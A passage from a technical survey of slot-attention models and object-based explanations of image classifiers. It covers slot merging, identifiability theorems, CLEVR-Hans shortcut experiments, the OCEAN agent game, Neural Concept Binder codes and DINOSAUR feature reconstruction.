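In the example with three slots, the new slot ends up very slightly ahead of slot A on both ball patches, so slot A wins no patches and its quality is zero. During training, the method selects slots in order of quality, skipping any that mostly repeat what is already covered, until the selected slots cover 80% of the patches. It then reconstructs from those slots. After training, all slots compete for patches again, and the number that win any patches varies with the image.

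On COCO, a collection of more cluttered photographs, adding the quality criterion raised mBO per object from 25.3% to 35.0%, and skipping repeats raised it to 36.7%. The slots also held more usable information than AdaSlot's. A small network given a single slot named the object's class correctly 59.6% of the time, compared with 49.3% for AdaSlot.

Chatzisavvas and colleagues instead keep the fixed number and merge slots that overlap. For two slots with weights pₙ and rₙ on patch n, the overlap is

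overlap = Σₙ pₙ rₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + rₙ − pₙ rₙ)

If two slots share the ball equally, each has a weight of 0.5 on each of its patches, so their overlap is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. Two slots with no patches in common have an overlap of zero. The method merges the pair with the largest overlap, recalculates the overlaps, and repeats until no pair exceeds a threshold set from the overlaps seen in training. The merged slot is a weighted average of the two vectors, and its attention map is the sum of their maps.

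They added merging to two existing models, DINOSAUR and SPOT, which reconstruct a pretrained encoder's features instead of pixels. The table shows mBO per object for MOVi-C and per class for VOC, where all the dogs in a photograph count as one region.

| Model | MOVi-C, per object (%) | VOC, per class (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, fixed number | 42.4 | 51.2 |
| DINOSAUR with merging | 48.4 | 55.3 |
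| SPOT, fixed number | 47.3 | 55.6 |
| SPOT with merging | 49.5 | 57.4 |
| AdaSlot | 35.6 | not reported |
| QASA | 46.9 | 57.9 |

AdaSlot uses a simpler decoder than the other models, and QASA scored 42.2% on MOVi-C with the same kind of decoder. SPOT with a fixed number of slots does slightly better than QASA on this dataset. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the number of objects varying less in synthetic scenes, which makes a well-chosen fixed number more effective.

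Merging also shows that surplus slots hold useful information about the objects. When Chatzisavvas and colleagues switched off the overlapping slots in DINOSAUR without merging them, the VOC score stayed at about 51%, so the gain came from combining the vectors. In one photograph of a dog, a classifier gave dog a probability of 18% and sheep 44% when it received the original slot, but dog 67% and sheep 17% when it received the merged slot. An explanation that showed only the original slot would have left out some of the evidence for a dog.

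Even the best scores in the table are below 60%. Merging works only on pairs of slots and uses a threshold that doesn't adapt to the scene. None of these methods checks whether a group of patches is something a person would call an object.

### What identifiability results prove

Theorists have asked under what conditions a model trained without labels is guaranteed to find the right objects. This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data and assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the slots.

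The earliest such result for object-centric models comes from Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They assume that a process f renders each image x from K groups of hidden properties z₁, …, z_K, one per object, so that x = f(z₁, …, z_K). The process must satisfy two conditions.

- **Compositionality:** each pixel depends on at most one object.
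- **Irreducibility:** no object's pixels can be divided into two parts that share no information.

To define shared information, they use the matrix J_S, which records how the pixels in a region S respond to small changes in the object's properties. Its rank counts the independent ways in which those pixels can change. Two parts S and T of an object share information if

rank(J_{S∪T}) < rank(J_S) + rank(J_T)

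Changing a ball's colour, for instance, affects both halves of the ball, so the whole ball has fewer independent ways to change than the total for its halves counted separately. A ball and a dog together have exactly as many as the total for each counted separately, so the pair doesn't count as a single object.

According to the theorem, a model recovers the true objects if it loses no information about the image and its own decoder is also compositional. Each slot then contains all the properties of one object and nothing else. The proof relies on the slots together having exactly enough room to store every property once. If one slot drew pixels of both the dog and the ball, it would need more room than it has, because even part of an object depends on properties shared with the rest of that object. The model would then have to lose information or use two slots to draw the same pixel, and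 the theorem's conditions rule out both.

Photographs don't meet these conditions exactly. Where the dog's shadow falls on the ball, the pixels depend on both objects, and the same is true of reflections and glass. Practical slots also often have many more entries than an object has properties, so the counting argument doesn't strictly apply. Still, Brady and colleagues found that, on synthetic images, existing models that came closer to meeting the conditions also recovered the objects better.

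The theorem allows each slot to encode its object's properties in any reversible way, so it doesn't guarantee that one entry stands for colour and another for shape. Some later designs add mechanisms that divide each slot into blocks for separate attributes.

Checking compositionality directly is expensive. Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, estimate that it would take at least 125 gigabytes of graphics memory for a fairly small network. They replace the condition on the decoder with one on the slots. In their version of slot attention, each slot is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with a mean, a variance and a share π_i of the image's patches. The share becomes part of the competition:

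A_{n,i} = π_i N(kₙ; q_i, σ_i²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(kₙ; qⱼ, σⱼ²)

Here N(kₙ; q_i, σ_i²) is the density of slot i's distribution at the key of patch n. An unused slot's share falls towards zero, and the model can then drop it, which is another way to adapt the number of slots.

Averaged over the whole data set, these distributions form one large mixture of Gaussians. Kori and colleagues prove that if the slots follow such a mixture, and if each object in a scene has its own block of hidden properties, the slots are identifiable. This means that two models that fit the images equally well would learn the same slots, up to their order and an affine transformation (a combination of stretching, rotating and shifting). Their experiments on simple two-dimensional data and on image benchmarks agree with this.

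That makes an explanation more reproducible, since its rows would no longer depend on the random start of training. Whether the rows are objects still depends on the assumed mixture matching how the scenes were generated. If it doesn't match, two training runs could produce identical slots, including one that groups everything brown instead of a single object.

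## What have slot-based explanations shown on synthetic scenes?

Much of the evidence about slot-based explanations comes from computer-generated scenes. The people who build these scenes know every object in them and write the rule that determines the right answer, so they can check whether a model's explanation lists the objects that should matter. They can also plant a misleading feature and see whether the explanation reveals it.

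### Scenes with a planted shortcut

CLEVR is a collection of rendered scenes in which cubes, spheres and cylinders stand on a plain background. Each object has one of eight colours, is large or small, and has a rubber or metal surface. Stammer and colleagues used the same rendering software to build CLEVR-Hans, in which the class of an image depends on a combination of objects. The name refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's unintended cues. The smaller version, CLEVR-Hans3, has three classes:

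| Class | Rule | Confounder in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

A confounder is a feature that goes with the right label in the training data but isn't part of the rule. The validation images contain the same confounders. In the test images, the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be rubber or metal, so the confounders no longer help predict the label, as with the shuffled colours in ColorMNIST. CLEVR-Hans7 adds four classes, some of which depend on the position and number of objects, such as three spheres in the left half of the image.

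The object-based model that Stammer and colleagues tested on these scenes represents each image as a table with one row per object. They first trained a slot attention module on ordinary CLEVR scenes, using labels for every object's properties. The module produces up to ten rows, with columns for the possible shapes, sizes, colours and materials and three more for position. The model keeps only the highest-scoring colour, so the row for a grey cube has a 1 under "grey" and a 0 under the other seven colours. It treats shape and size the same way.

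A Set Transformer then predicts the class from the table. Two self-attention layers update each row with information from the others, so the row for a cube can also encode that a cylinder is present. Another attention layer combines the rows into one vector, and a linear layer computes the class scores from it.

Integrated gradients then assigns an importance value to every entry in the table, and Stammer and colleagues keep the positive values. For each object with a value above a threshold, they also display the attention map of its slot. The user sees where the important objects are and which of their properties raised the score.

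The importance values don't show how the entries work together, however. Suppose that z₁ is 1 when the image has a large cube and z₂ is 1 when it has a large cylinder. A model that needs both could compute z₁ × z₂. When both are present, integrated gradients gives z₁ an importance of

1 × ∫₀¹ α dα = ½

and z₂ gets the same. A model that computes (z₁ + z₂)/2 and gives half the score for either object also has importances of ½ and ½. Every rule in CLEVR-Hans3 requires two objects together, and a table of importances can't confirm that the model learned the "and".

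### Correcting a model through its explanation

Explanatory interactive learning lets a user correct a model by objecting to its explanations. The user marks which entries should matter, and an extra term in the training objective pushes the importance values towards those marks. Stammer and colleagues mostly used the squared difference:

loss = λ × (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d (A_{i,d} − e_{i,d})²

Here e_{i,d} is the importance of entry d for image i, and A_{i,d} is 1 if the entry should matter and 0 if it shouldn't. N is the number of images, and λ sets the weight of the correction relative to the ordinary classification error. Suppose the importances for a large grey cube are 0.3 for "large", 0.1 for "cube" and 0.6 for "grey", and the user marks them 1, 1 and 0. This image contributes 0.49 + 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.66, and training can reduce that by making the model rely less on "grey" and more on the other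 two.

This form requires a user who knows what the model should use. Often a user knows only what it shouldn't use, as in the instruction "never focus on the color". To express that instruction, the user sets A to 1 in every colour column of every row and to 0 elsewhere. The extra term is then

loss = λ Σᵢ Σ_d (A_{i,d} × ∂/∂z_{i,d} Σ_k log ŷ_{i,k})²

where z_{i,d} is the entry itself and ŷ_{i,k} is the probability that the model gives to class k. If small changes to the colour entries leave the probabilities alone, the derivatives are zero and so is the penalty. One instruction covers the whole training set, whereas a correction to heatmaps needs a mask for each image. But the penalty concerns only small changes. Real colour entries are either 0 or 1, so a low penalty doesn't guarantee that switching a cube from grey to red would leave the answer unchanged.

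The table shows the average accuracy over five training runs. The CNN is a standard convolutional network, which received corrections to its Grad-CAM heatmaps instead.

| Benchmark and model | Confounded, before (%) | Confounded, after (%) | Unconfounded, before (%) | Unconfounded, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, CNN | 99.6 | 99.7 | 70.3 | 70.8 |
| CLEVR-Hans3, object table | 98.6 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 91.3 |
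| CLEVR-Hans7, CNN | 96.1 | 96.1 | 84.5 | 89.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, object table | 96.9 | 98.8 | 91.0 | 95.0 |

The object-based model's 17-point drop on CLEVR-Hans3 shows that it learned the shortcut too. Correcting its explanations recovered more than half of that loss, so the importance values must have had some connection to how the model made its decisions. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the slot attention module's table with the true one, the corrected model was almost perfect, which suggests most of the remaining errors came from misread objects.

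The comparison with the CNN is less clear. Correcting the CNN's heatmaps had almost no effect on CLEVR-Hans3 but added nearly five points on CLEVR-Hans7. Stammer and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is weaker in the larger set because large grey cubes also appear in images of other classes. The object-based model also had help that the CNN lacked. Its slot attention module had learned from labels for every object's properties, and the simulated user gave it the true class rule, including the relevant properties, while the CNN's user could only outline the right objects. The method is partly meant to allow corrections about properties, which a heatmap can't express, but part of the ten-point gain still came from giving the model the rule it was supposed to learn.

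A more realistic test used a single instruction to ignore grey in all images. Accuracy on class 1 rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the overall figure averages the three classes, average accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Perhaps the penalty also made the network less sensitive to properties it needed. The results varied by several points between runs, but a user who removed a shortcut this way would still need to check the other classes.

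Stammer and colleagues also measured how far the importance values were from the true rule. On CLEVR-Hans3 this distance fell by 73% after correction. Because training had pushed the values toward the rule, the accuracy on unconfounded images is better evidence that the model itself had changed. The distance fell by only 29% for the two CLEVR-Hans7 classes that require counting, which Stammer and colleagues attribute to the Set Transformer's weakness at counting.

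### Two agents that choose the evidence

OCEAN, a model by Teoh and colleagues, explains a classification by showing which slots the classifier received. It needs no labels for the objects' properties. Two small networks, called players, take turns picking a slot and giving a probability for every class. After each turn, both players receive the chosen slot. The game ends when both predict the same class with more than 70% confidence, or when they run out of turns. The explanation is the sequence of chosen slots, shown as small pictures alongside the players' predictions.

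Each player has two memories. The one it uses to classify starts empty and takes in only the chosen slots. The one it uses to choose goes through all the slots before the game begins. During training, a player's reward on each turn is

r = p − p₀

where p is the probability it gives to the right class and p₀ is a fixed baseline, such as the probability of a random guess. Teoh and colleagues also tried rewarding each player for improving on the other's last probability. They dropped this version because players could earn more by giving low probabilities early in the game and raising them later. Training alternates between the players and the slot attention module, which gets a share of the reward so that its slots become more useful for classification.

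Teoh and colleagues compared OCEAN with a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, and with a plain classifier that receives all the slots at once. Multi-dSprites contains flat coloured shapes. The ranges cover different image sizes and versions of the game.

| Test images | ResNet (%) | Plain slot classifier (%) | OCEAN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3, confounded | 93.1 | 86.6–87.9 | 78.5–82.0 |
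| CLEVR-Hans3, unconfounded | 60.9 | 85.6–88.8 | 52.6–55.3 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, confounded | 90.3 | 85.3–86.7 | 65.6–77.6 |
| CLEVR-Hans7, unconfounded | 83.5 | 86.4–86.7 | 59.2–71.0 |
| Multi-dSprites | 83.2 | 92.7 | 63.4–79.8 |

The plain slot classifier did about equally well with and without the confounders, and on unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3 it beat the ResNet by about 25 to 28 points. That is encouraging for slots, but the classifier doesn't explain its predictions by itself. OCEAN, which provides explanations, classified little more than half of the same images correctly, compared with a third for random guessing.

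Teoh and colleagues give two reasons. The players see only part of the image when they classify it, and each slot mixes colour, size and shape in a way that makes them hard to separate. The second reason doesn't fit well with the plain classifier's results. *Object-Centric Explananda via Agent Negotiation* (Teoh, 2025), the thesis behind OCEAN, also reports a version that left the slots as they were before the game. It scored 53.0% on unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3, so the extra training of the slots wasn't responsible either. This suggests choosing a few slots in turn was a large part of the problem.

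In one example from the thesis, the players became very confident about a confounded image of class 1 after choosing only the large grey cube, although the rule also requires a large cylinder. A viewer who knows the rule can see that the cylinder is missing from the explanation and suspect a shortcut, which a heatmap over several objects might have hidden.

The players' agreement is weak evidence that they are right. On unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3, the players in one version agreed on 96% of the images, but that version classified only 55% correctly. The exchange between players also added little to accuracy. On unconfounded CLEVR-Hans7, one player scored 67.6%, compared with 70.2% for two and 68.5% for three, and Teoh notes that the settings had been tuned for two.

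The explanation also doesn't show why a player chose each slot, although the player processed all ten or so slots before picking one. A player that has already worked out the class from the full set could in principle learn to pick certain slots as a signal to the classifiers, which also receive the number of each chosen slot. On Multi-dSprites, more than a fifth of the chosen slots contained no object. Teoh interprets some of these empty choices as a way of passing when the players already agree. The accuracy figures can't distinguish passing from signalling, but a test that replaced the contents of the chosen slots could.

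### What the survey measured

Teoh and colleagues also compared OCEAN's explanations with four post-hoc ones in a survey. Participants saw an explanation without the original image and guessed which of three classes the model had predicted. They then rated six statements from 1 to 5, including ones about clarity, relevance and whether the explanation would help them find errors.

| Explanation | Average rating | Right guesses, Multi-dSprites (%) | Right guesses, CLEVR-Hans7 (%) |
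|---|---|---|---|
| OCEAN | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| LIME | 4.0 | 92 | 100 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.8 | 73 | 96 |
| Gradient SHAP | 3.4 | 65 | 100 |
| Grad-CAM on slots | 3.2 | 85 | 81 |

Gradient SHAP is related to integrated gradients and scores individual pixels. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the number of participants, but 26 is the smallest number that fits all the percentages (for example, 24 of 26 is 92% and 17 of 26 is 65%). The participants were volunteers and included friends of Teoh. Each method was shown with only one image from each data set, and the images differed between methods, so an easy image could have raised a method's score. Teoh gives the guesses little weight for this reason, and the same problem affects the ratings.

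The lowest-rated method, Grad-CAM on slots, was also object-based. It used the plain slot classifier and blacked out the less important slots, leaving the important objects in a single picture. OCEAN showed its objects one at a time, next to the players' claims. Since both methods used objects, the 1.3-point difference in their ratings must come from something else, such as the layout, the claims or the choice of images.

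A less accurate model could still get high ratings because participants were judging whether they could follow the explanation. A clear account of a bad decision can be useful, but only if people notice that the decision was bad. Participants gave OCEAN 4.3 for the statement that it would help them identify errors or biases, but the survey contained no errors for them to find. A stronger test would show people a mix of right and wrong predictions, such as the one based on the grey cube alone, and count how many of the wrong ones they caught.

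### Properties without labels

A picture of a large grey cube doesn't show whether its colour mattered. Stammer and colleagues' table does, but their slot attention module needed labels for the properties. SysBinder, a variant of slot attention, tries to separate the properties without labels by dividing every slot into blocks. Each block has its own codebook, a set of learned vectors, and the model replaces the block's content with a weighted mixture of them:

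s ← softmax(s Mᵀ / √D) M

Here s is the block's content, M is the codebook with one vector per row, and D is the length of a block. All objects share the codebooks, which makes it efficient to store colour in one block, shape in another, and so on. As in ordinary slot attention, the model is trained to reconstruct the image.

*Neural Concept Binder* (2024) adds a step that turns the blocks into discrete codes. After training SysBinder, the researchers collect the contents of each block from many images and group them with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of clusters set in advance. They store each cluster's average and some typical members. For a new object, the model finds the nearest stored vector in each block and outputs its cluster number, so a red ball might become A3, B1, C7 and so on. In CLEVR, up to 16 cluster numbers replace the 2,048 numbers in a slot.

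The codes lose little information. Simple decision trees predicted the properties of CLEVR objects with 97.3% accuracy from the codes and 98.9% from the full slots. With only 20 training examples, accuracy was higher from the codes (88.6%) than from the full slots (79.1%).

A code such as C7 means nothing to a user until they inspect what it covers, and *Neural Concept Binder* describes four ways to do this. A user can look at examples from one cluster, or compare examples from two clusters to see why an object belongs to one rather than the other. A user can also intervene by replacing one block of an object's code with a stored block from another cluster, after which the decoder redraws the picture. If a cylinder turns into a cube, the block encodes shape. The distances between clusters show which ones the model treats as similar. The redrawn picture shows what the code stands for, but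 not how a classifier uses it, because the classifier is a separate network.

Users can also revise the codes without retraining the slots. In one model, two clusters in the colour block both contained purple objects, and a third had no clear meaning. A user can merge the first two by giving their stored vectors the same number, and delete the third by removing its vectors. Users can also add a cluster by storing examples of it.

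The researchers tested the codes on CLEVR-Sudoku, a puzzle in which pictures of objects replace the digits. All the pictures for one digit share certain properties, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere. A decision tree learns the digits from one to ten examples of each, and an ordinary Sudoku program then fills in the 30 empty cells. Misreading just one of the pictures in the 51 filled cells can make the puzzle unsolvable. If each picture independently had a 98% chance of being read correctly, all 51 would be right only 36% of the time. The easier version uses only colour and shape, and the full version adds size and material. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with one and with ten examples per digit.

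| Source of the codes | Easier, 1 example | Easier, 10 examples | Full, 1 example | Full, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention trained with labels | 35.2 | 44.4 | 54.9 | 77.7 |
| SysBinder's own discrete codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural Concept Binder | 6.1 | 63.2 | 0.01 | 38.2 |
| After revision by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 61.8 | 1.1 | 27.8 |
| After revision by a simulated person | 54.4 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 49.0 |

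With ten examples, the unlabelled codes beat the labelled model on the easier puzzles but solved only about half as many of the full ones as it did. These are averages over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 points in both ten-example columns. How well the blocks separate the properties seems to depend partly on luck. GPT-4, a model from 2023, described the example pictures inconsistently and removed useful clusters from the full version. The simulated person was a decision tree that was given the true properties and deleted clusters it didn't need, so the last row is closer to an upper estimate of what a careful person might achieve.

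Each picture in a CLEVR-Sudoku puzzle shows only one object, and the researchers also built the clusters from single-object images. The puzzle therefore tests whether the codes separate properties, but hardly tests whether the slots separate objects.

*Neural Concept Binder* also uses these codes to explain a classifier, a Set Transformer trained on a version of CLEVR-Hans3 with one object per image. For class 1, "a large grey cube", integrated gradients picked out the codes C4, H5, K5, O13 and P6. On inspection, K5 stood for "large" and the other four all covered grey objects, though H5 also covered red ones. The researchers summarised this as "a large gray object", but a reader has to look up all five codes to learn the object's size and colour. The explanation leaves out the cube shape, probably rightly, because size and colour are enough to separate this class from the other two.

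The repetition also affects corrections. In another experiment, where grey was a confounder, accuracy fell from 99.2% on confounded images to 79.3% on unconfounded ones. Setting the grey codes to zero and retraining the classifier worked better than adding a penalty to the loss. It also gives a firmer guarantee, since the classifier can't use a code it never receives, but only if the user finds all the codes that carry information about grey.

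### Better blocks or a few labels

The quality of the codes depends on how well SysBinder separates the properties in the first place. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LINSLOT*, argue that dividing every slot into equal blocks while the slots are still forming may hold the method back. Their model, LinSlot, finds the slots first and then extracts the properties from each finished slot. It assumes that a slot is approximately a sum with one term for each property:

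s ≈ f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f_M(c_M) + b

Here c₁ might be the block for colour and c₂ the block for shape, each f is a learned function, and b is a constant vector. If this holds, changing an object from red to blue shifts its slot by the same vector for every object. Adding that vector to the slot of a red ball should give the slot of an otherwise identical blue ball. Gandhi and colleagues use this to edit images.

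To find the blocks, LinSlot measures each slot along a set of learned directions. The blocks then compete for these measurements over several rounds, much as slots compete for patches. Training minimises the error in the redrawn image plus a penalty on the distance between each slot and the sum rebuilt from its blocks.

Gandhi and colleagues prove that, for given slots, the assumptions determine the blocks up to their order and a shift. The functions must consist of linear pieces, and the blocks together must have no more entries than the slot. The number of possible values for one property also must not equal the product of the numbers for two others. Otherwise, a property with 16 values could be mistaken for a combination of one with eight and one with two. CLEVR meets this last condition, because its named properties have three, eight, two and two values. The theorem starts from finished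 slots, so it doesn't help if a slot contains half a ball and half a dog.

The experiments show better scores than earlier methods on DCI, a measure of how closely the blocks and the true properties correspond one to one. They cover the discovery of properties and image editing, not explanations of a classifier's answers. But the sum would suit explanation well. A linear classifier with weights w would give a slot the score

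w · s ≈ w · f₁(c₁) + … + w · f_M(c_M) + w · b

so each property would have its own contribution to the answer, with no need for integrated gradients. The contributions would be only as accurate as the approximation.

A person still has to name unlabelled blocks. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) ask how few labels a model needs during training to learn the names. Their model reserves separate parts of each slot for shape, colour, size, material, position and whether the slot contains an object. It learns to reconstruct every image, but only a small share of the images have property labels. For those images, an algorithm matches each labelled object with the slot that fits it best. The model then writes out statements such as color(obj_3, red), and a program called Popper searches for a logical rule that fits these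 statements.

The table shows the accuracy on CLEVR for different shares of labelled images. One per cent corresponds to 700 images.

| Images with labels | Shape (%) | Colour (%) | Size (%) | Material (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 5% | 80.8 | 44.5 | 96.1 | 90.4 |
| 25% | 84.1 | 82.1 | 97.5 | 93.9 |
| 100% | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |

The model learned very little about colour from 700 labelled images, since random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even so, Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere" with 1% of the labels. The rule is correct and easy to read, but an explanation that applied it to a particular sphere would often get the sphere's colour wrong. Popper needed about 25% of the labels to find a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. For "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube", which also depends on position,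 25% of the labels was not enough, but 75% was. Even with all the labels, only about 81% of the rows would have all four properties right if the errors are independent.

### What synthetic scenes leave out

CLEVR objects have smooth surfaces in a single colour. After further training on CLEVR-Tex, a version with patterned surfaces, Tiwari and colleagues' model identified 91% of shapes and 98.5% of sizes, but only 22% of colours. A model trained on three-dimensional scenes failed completely on flat drawings of them. Property labels that are reliable on one set of rendered images can therefore be mostly wrong on another, and photographs vary far more than rendered images do.

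Larger images also made the pictures in the explanations harder to read. Teoh found that doubling the width and height from 64 to 128 pixels made the slots' masks much worse, with uneven areas that didn't isolate the objects cleanly. OCEAN's accuracy on unconfounded CLEVR-Hans3 still rose slightly, so the problem didn't show up in the accuracy score.

The class rules in CLEVR-Hans also favour object-based explanations. Every class depends on whole objects and a short list of properties, and Stammer and colleagues' table has a column for each property. No class depends on a texture, a part of an object or the scene as a whole. In a photograph, the property that decides the answer may have no column, and nobody has a complete list of properties to check against. The corrections came from simulated users who knew the true rule, or at least the true properties. Real users would have to recognise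 a confounder without being told there was one.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested real images, from two collections of skin lesion photographs. On one, HAM, the model had to choose among seven diagnoses. With labels for 1% of the images, using two slots, one for the lesion and one for the surrounding skin, gave 67.7% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for a single slot. With labels for 75% of the images, the single slot was more accurate, at 90.0% compared with 76.5% for two slots.

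## Do slots still work on photographs, or do segmentation models do better?

The slot models that did well on CLEVR mostly learned to separate objects by reconstructing the pixels of each image. On photographs, this training tends to produce slots that follow colours or stripes instead of objects. Some researchers have kept slot attention but changed what the model reconstructs. Others take ready-made outlines from a segmentation model and encode each object separately. The choice affects how well the outlines in an explanation fit the objects and what other information each object's vector contains.

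### Why redrawing pixels fails

Suppose a photograph has four equal areas: a dog's dark fur, its white chest, dark grass and a pale path. Their brightness values are 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. A model has two slots, and each can draw only one brightness. If one slot covers the dog and the other covers the background, the best brightness for each is 0.55, and the mean squared error is 0.093. If one slot covers the dark areas and the other covers the pale ones, the error is only 0.0025. Training to reduce the error therefore puts the dog's fur and chest in different slots.

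Real slots can draw patterns, so they are less restricted than this. But in *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) suspect that something similar happens early in training. A model can reduce its error quickly by getting the colours roughly right, but this helps it separate objects only when each has a distinct colour, as in CLEVR. To test whether a stronger encoder would help, they gave slot attention a vision transformer pretrained on photographs, but the masks still came out as stripes when the model was trained to reconstruct pixels.

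### Reconstructing features instead

Seitzer and colleagues' own model, DINOSAUR, reconstructs the patch features of a pretrained encoder called DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. DINO learned from the photographs in ImageNet without using their labels, and its features tend to be similar across a single object. DINOSAUR keeps DINO frozen, groups the patch features into slots, and trains a decoder to predict the original features from the slots:

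loss = ‖y − h‖²

Here h contains DINO's features for all the patches and y contains the decoder's predictions. Suppose one entry in each feature vector measures how dog-like a patch is, with values of 0.9 for the fur, 0.8 for the chest, 0.1 for the grass and 0.2 for the path. Grouping by object now gives an error of 0.0025, and grouping by brightness gives 0.125, so the same kind of training now puts the dog's fur and chest in the same slot.

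The reconstruction target seems to matter more than the encoder. A convolutional encoder trained from scratch found objects about as well as the pretrained transformer when both reconstructed DINO's features. Reconstructing features from three other encoders trained without labels worked too. On COCO, the mean best overlap (mBO) per object was between 27.6% and 28.1% for all four targets.

*Slot-RAE* (2026) offers another explanation for the early failures: the small decoders of the time could not represent the appearance of natural images. Seitzer and colleagues' tests with larger encoders don't rule this out. Some later models reconstruct the pixels of photographs, but Singh and colleagues note that they use strong decoders such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. Like DINOSAUR, these models rely on a network already trained on many images.

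DINOSAUR was the first slot model to find objects in COCO and Pascal VOC photographs without labels, motion or depth. It located at least one object correctly in 67.2% of the images in a COCO test, compared with 58.8% for TokenCut, an earlier method without slots. Its masks were coarse, though, with 14 by 14 cells, so a ball 16 pixels wide would fill about one cell.

The choice of decoder also affected what counted as one object. Seitzer and colleagues compared a decoder that draws each slot separately with a transformer that draws from all the slots together. On VOC, the transformer raised mBO per class from 40.9% to 51.2%, but mBO per object only from 39.5% to 44.0%. The transformer tended to put related things, such as two dogs, into the same slot, which would be a serious problem for an explanation of how the model counted dogs.

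Reconstructing features has another drawback for explanations, because self-attention may already have mixed information about the dog into DINO's features for the ball. Seitzer and colleagues call their targets global features, in contrast to the local ones that an earlier slot model reconstructed. When the decoder draws each slot separately, the ball's slot has to reproduce the features inside its mask mostly by itself, so training pushes it to store whatever those features contain about the dog. Reconstructing pixels creates much less of this pressure, because a ball's colour depends on a nearby dog only through things like shadows and reflections. When a model reconstructs features, a clean outline around the ball is therefore weaker evidence that the slot describes only the ball, which was the second condition for a faithful explanation.

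### Answering questions from slots or patches

Finding objects is useful for visual reasoning only if a model can answer questions from them. In *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024) tested this by training 684 question-answering networks on 15 kinds of image representation. Each network was a transformer with 2, 5 or 15 layers. It received the image representation and an encoded question, and chose an answer from a fixed list.

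Three of the data sets contain synthetic images, and the other two, GQA and VQA-v2, contain photographs. GQA has 1,834 possible answers, and its questions require several steps of reasoning. The researchers kept only the yes/no and counting questions from VQA-v2. The table shows accuracy with the 15-layer network, except for VQA-v2, where the researchers used two layers because the larger networks overfitted.

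| Representation | CLEVR (%) | CLEVRTex (%) | Multi-dSprites (%) | GQA (%) | VQA-v2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patches | 98.9 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 51.3 | 58.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 94.3 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 51.1 | 61.3 |
| STEVE slots | 96.5 | 86.8 | 97.9 | 41.6 | 53.8 |
| Slot attention, larger encoder | 96.2 | 67.6 | 91.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Original slot attention | 92.5 | 55.3 | 95.4 | not reported | not reported |
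| One vector, cut into pieces | 54.5 | 51.9 | 76.8 | not reported | not reported |

DINOSAURv2 is DINOSAUR with DINOv2 as its encoder, and STEVE is a slot model designed for video. The original slot attention did well on plain shapes but scored only 55.3% on the patterned objects in CLEVRTex. The single vector came from an autoencoder that compresses the whole image, and it remained far behind even with more data, a larger network and longer training.

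DINOv2 and DINOSAURv2 make the fairest comparison because they use the same pretrained encoder. For each photograph, DINOv2 passes on 256 patches of 1,024 numbers each, while DINOSAURv2 passes on seven slots of 256 numbers each, less than 1% as many numbers in total. The slots still gave almost the same accuracy on GQA and higher accuracy on VQA-v2, including 41.7% on the counting questions compared with 37.8% for the patches.

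On GQA, the slots did better than the patches when the question-answering network had two layers, but the patches caught up at five. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues conclude that DINOv2's patches contain the necessary information, but that extracting it takes more computation. Slots therefore have an advantage for explanation, because a contribution is easier to follow through two layers and seven slots than through five layers and 256 patches, although even a two-layer transformer is much harder to follow than a weighted sum.

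A slot can capture an object's outline and still be a poor source of information about its colour, which would matter in a table of objects. On CLEVR, DINOSAURv2 answered 96.8% of questions about shape correctly but only 63.0% of those about colour. The network that received DINOv2's patches answered 99.7% of the colour questions correctly, so the colour information was present before the slots formed. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues found that DINOSAURv2's results on CLEVR depended heavily on its training settings, which may explain some of the loss. On Multi-dSprites, however, DINOSAURv2 also answered only 78.0% of colour questions correctly, compared with 91.2% for the original slot attention, which had to reproduce the colours.

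Accuracy is also a poor guide to whether the slots match objects. STEVE divided the CLEVRTex images poorly but had the second-highest accuracy among the slot models. Slot attention with the larger encoder had the second-best ARI, but its accuracy was 19 points lower than STEVE's. The researchers found that how well a model could predict each object's properties was a much better guide to its accuracy than how well it outlined the objects. Someone who wants explanations needs a model that does both well, and would have to test for both.

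### New combinations of familiar properties

Researchers have often argued that slots should help with compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar things. For example, a model that has seen red cubes and blue spheres should be able to answer questions about a blue cube. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests this in more depth than their 2025 workshop paper did.

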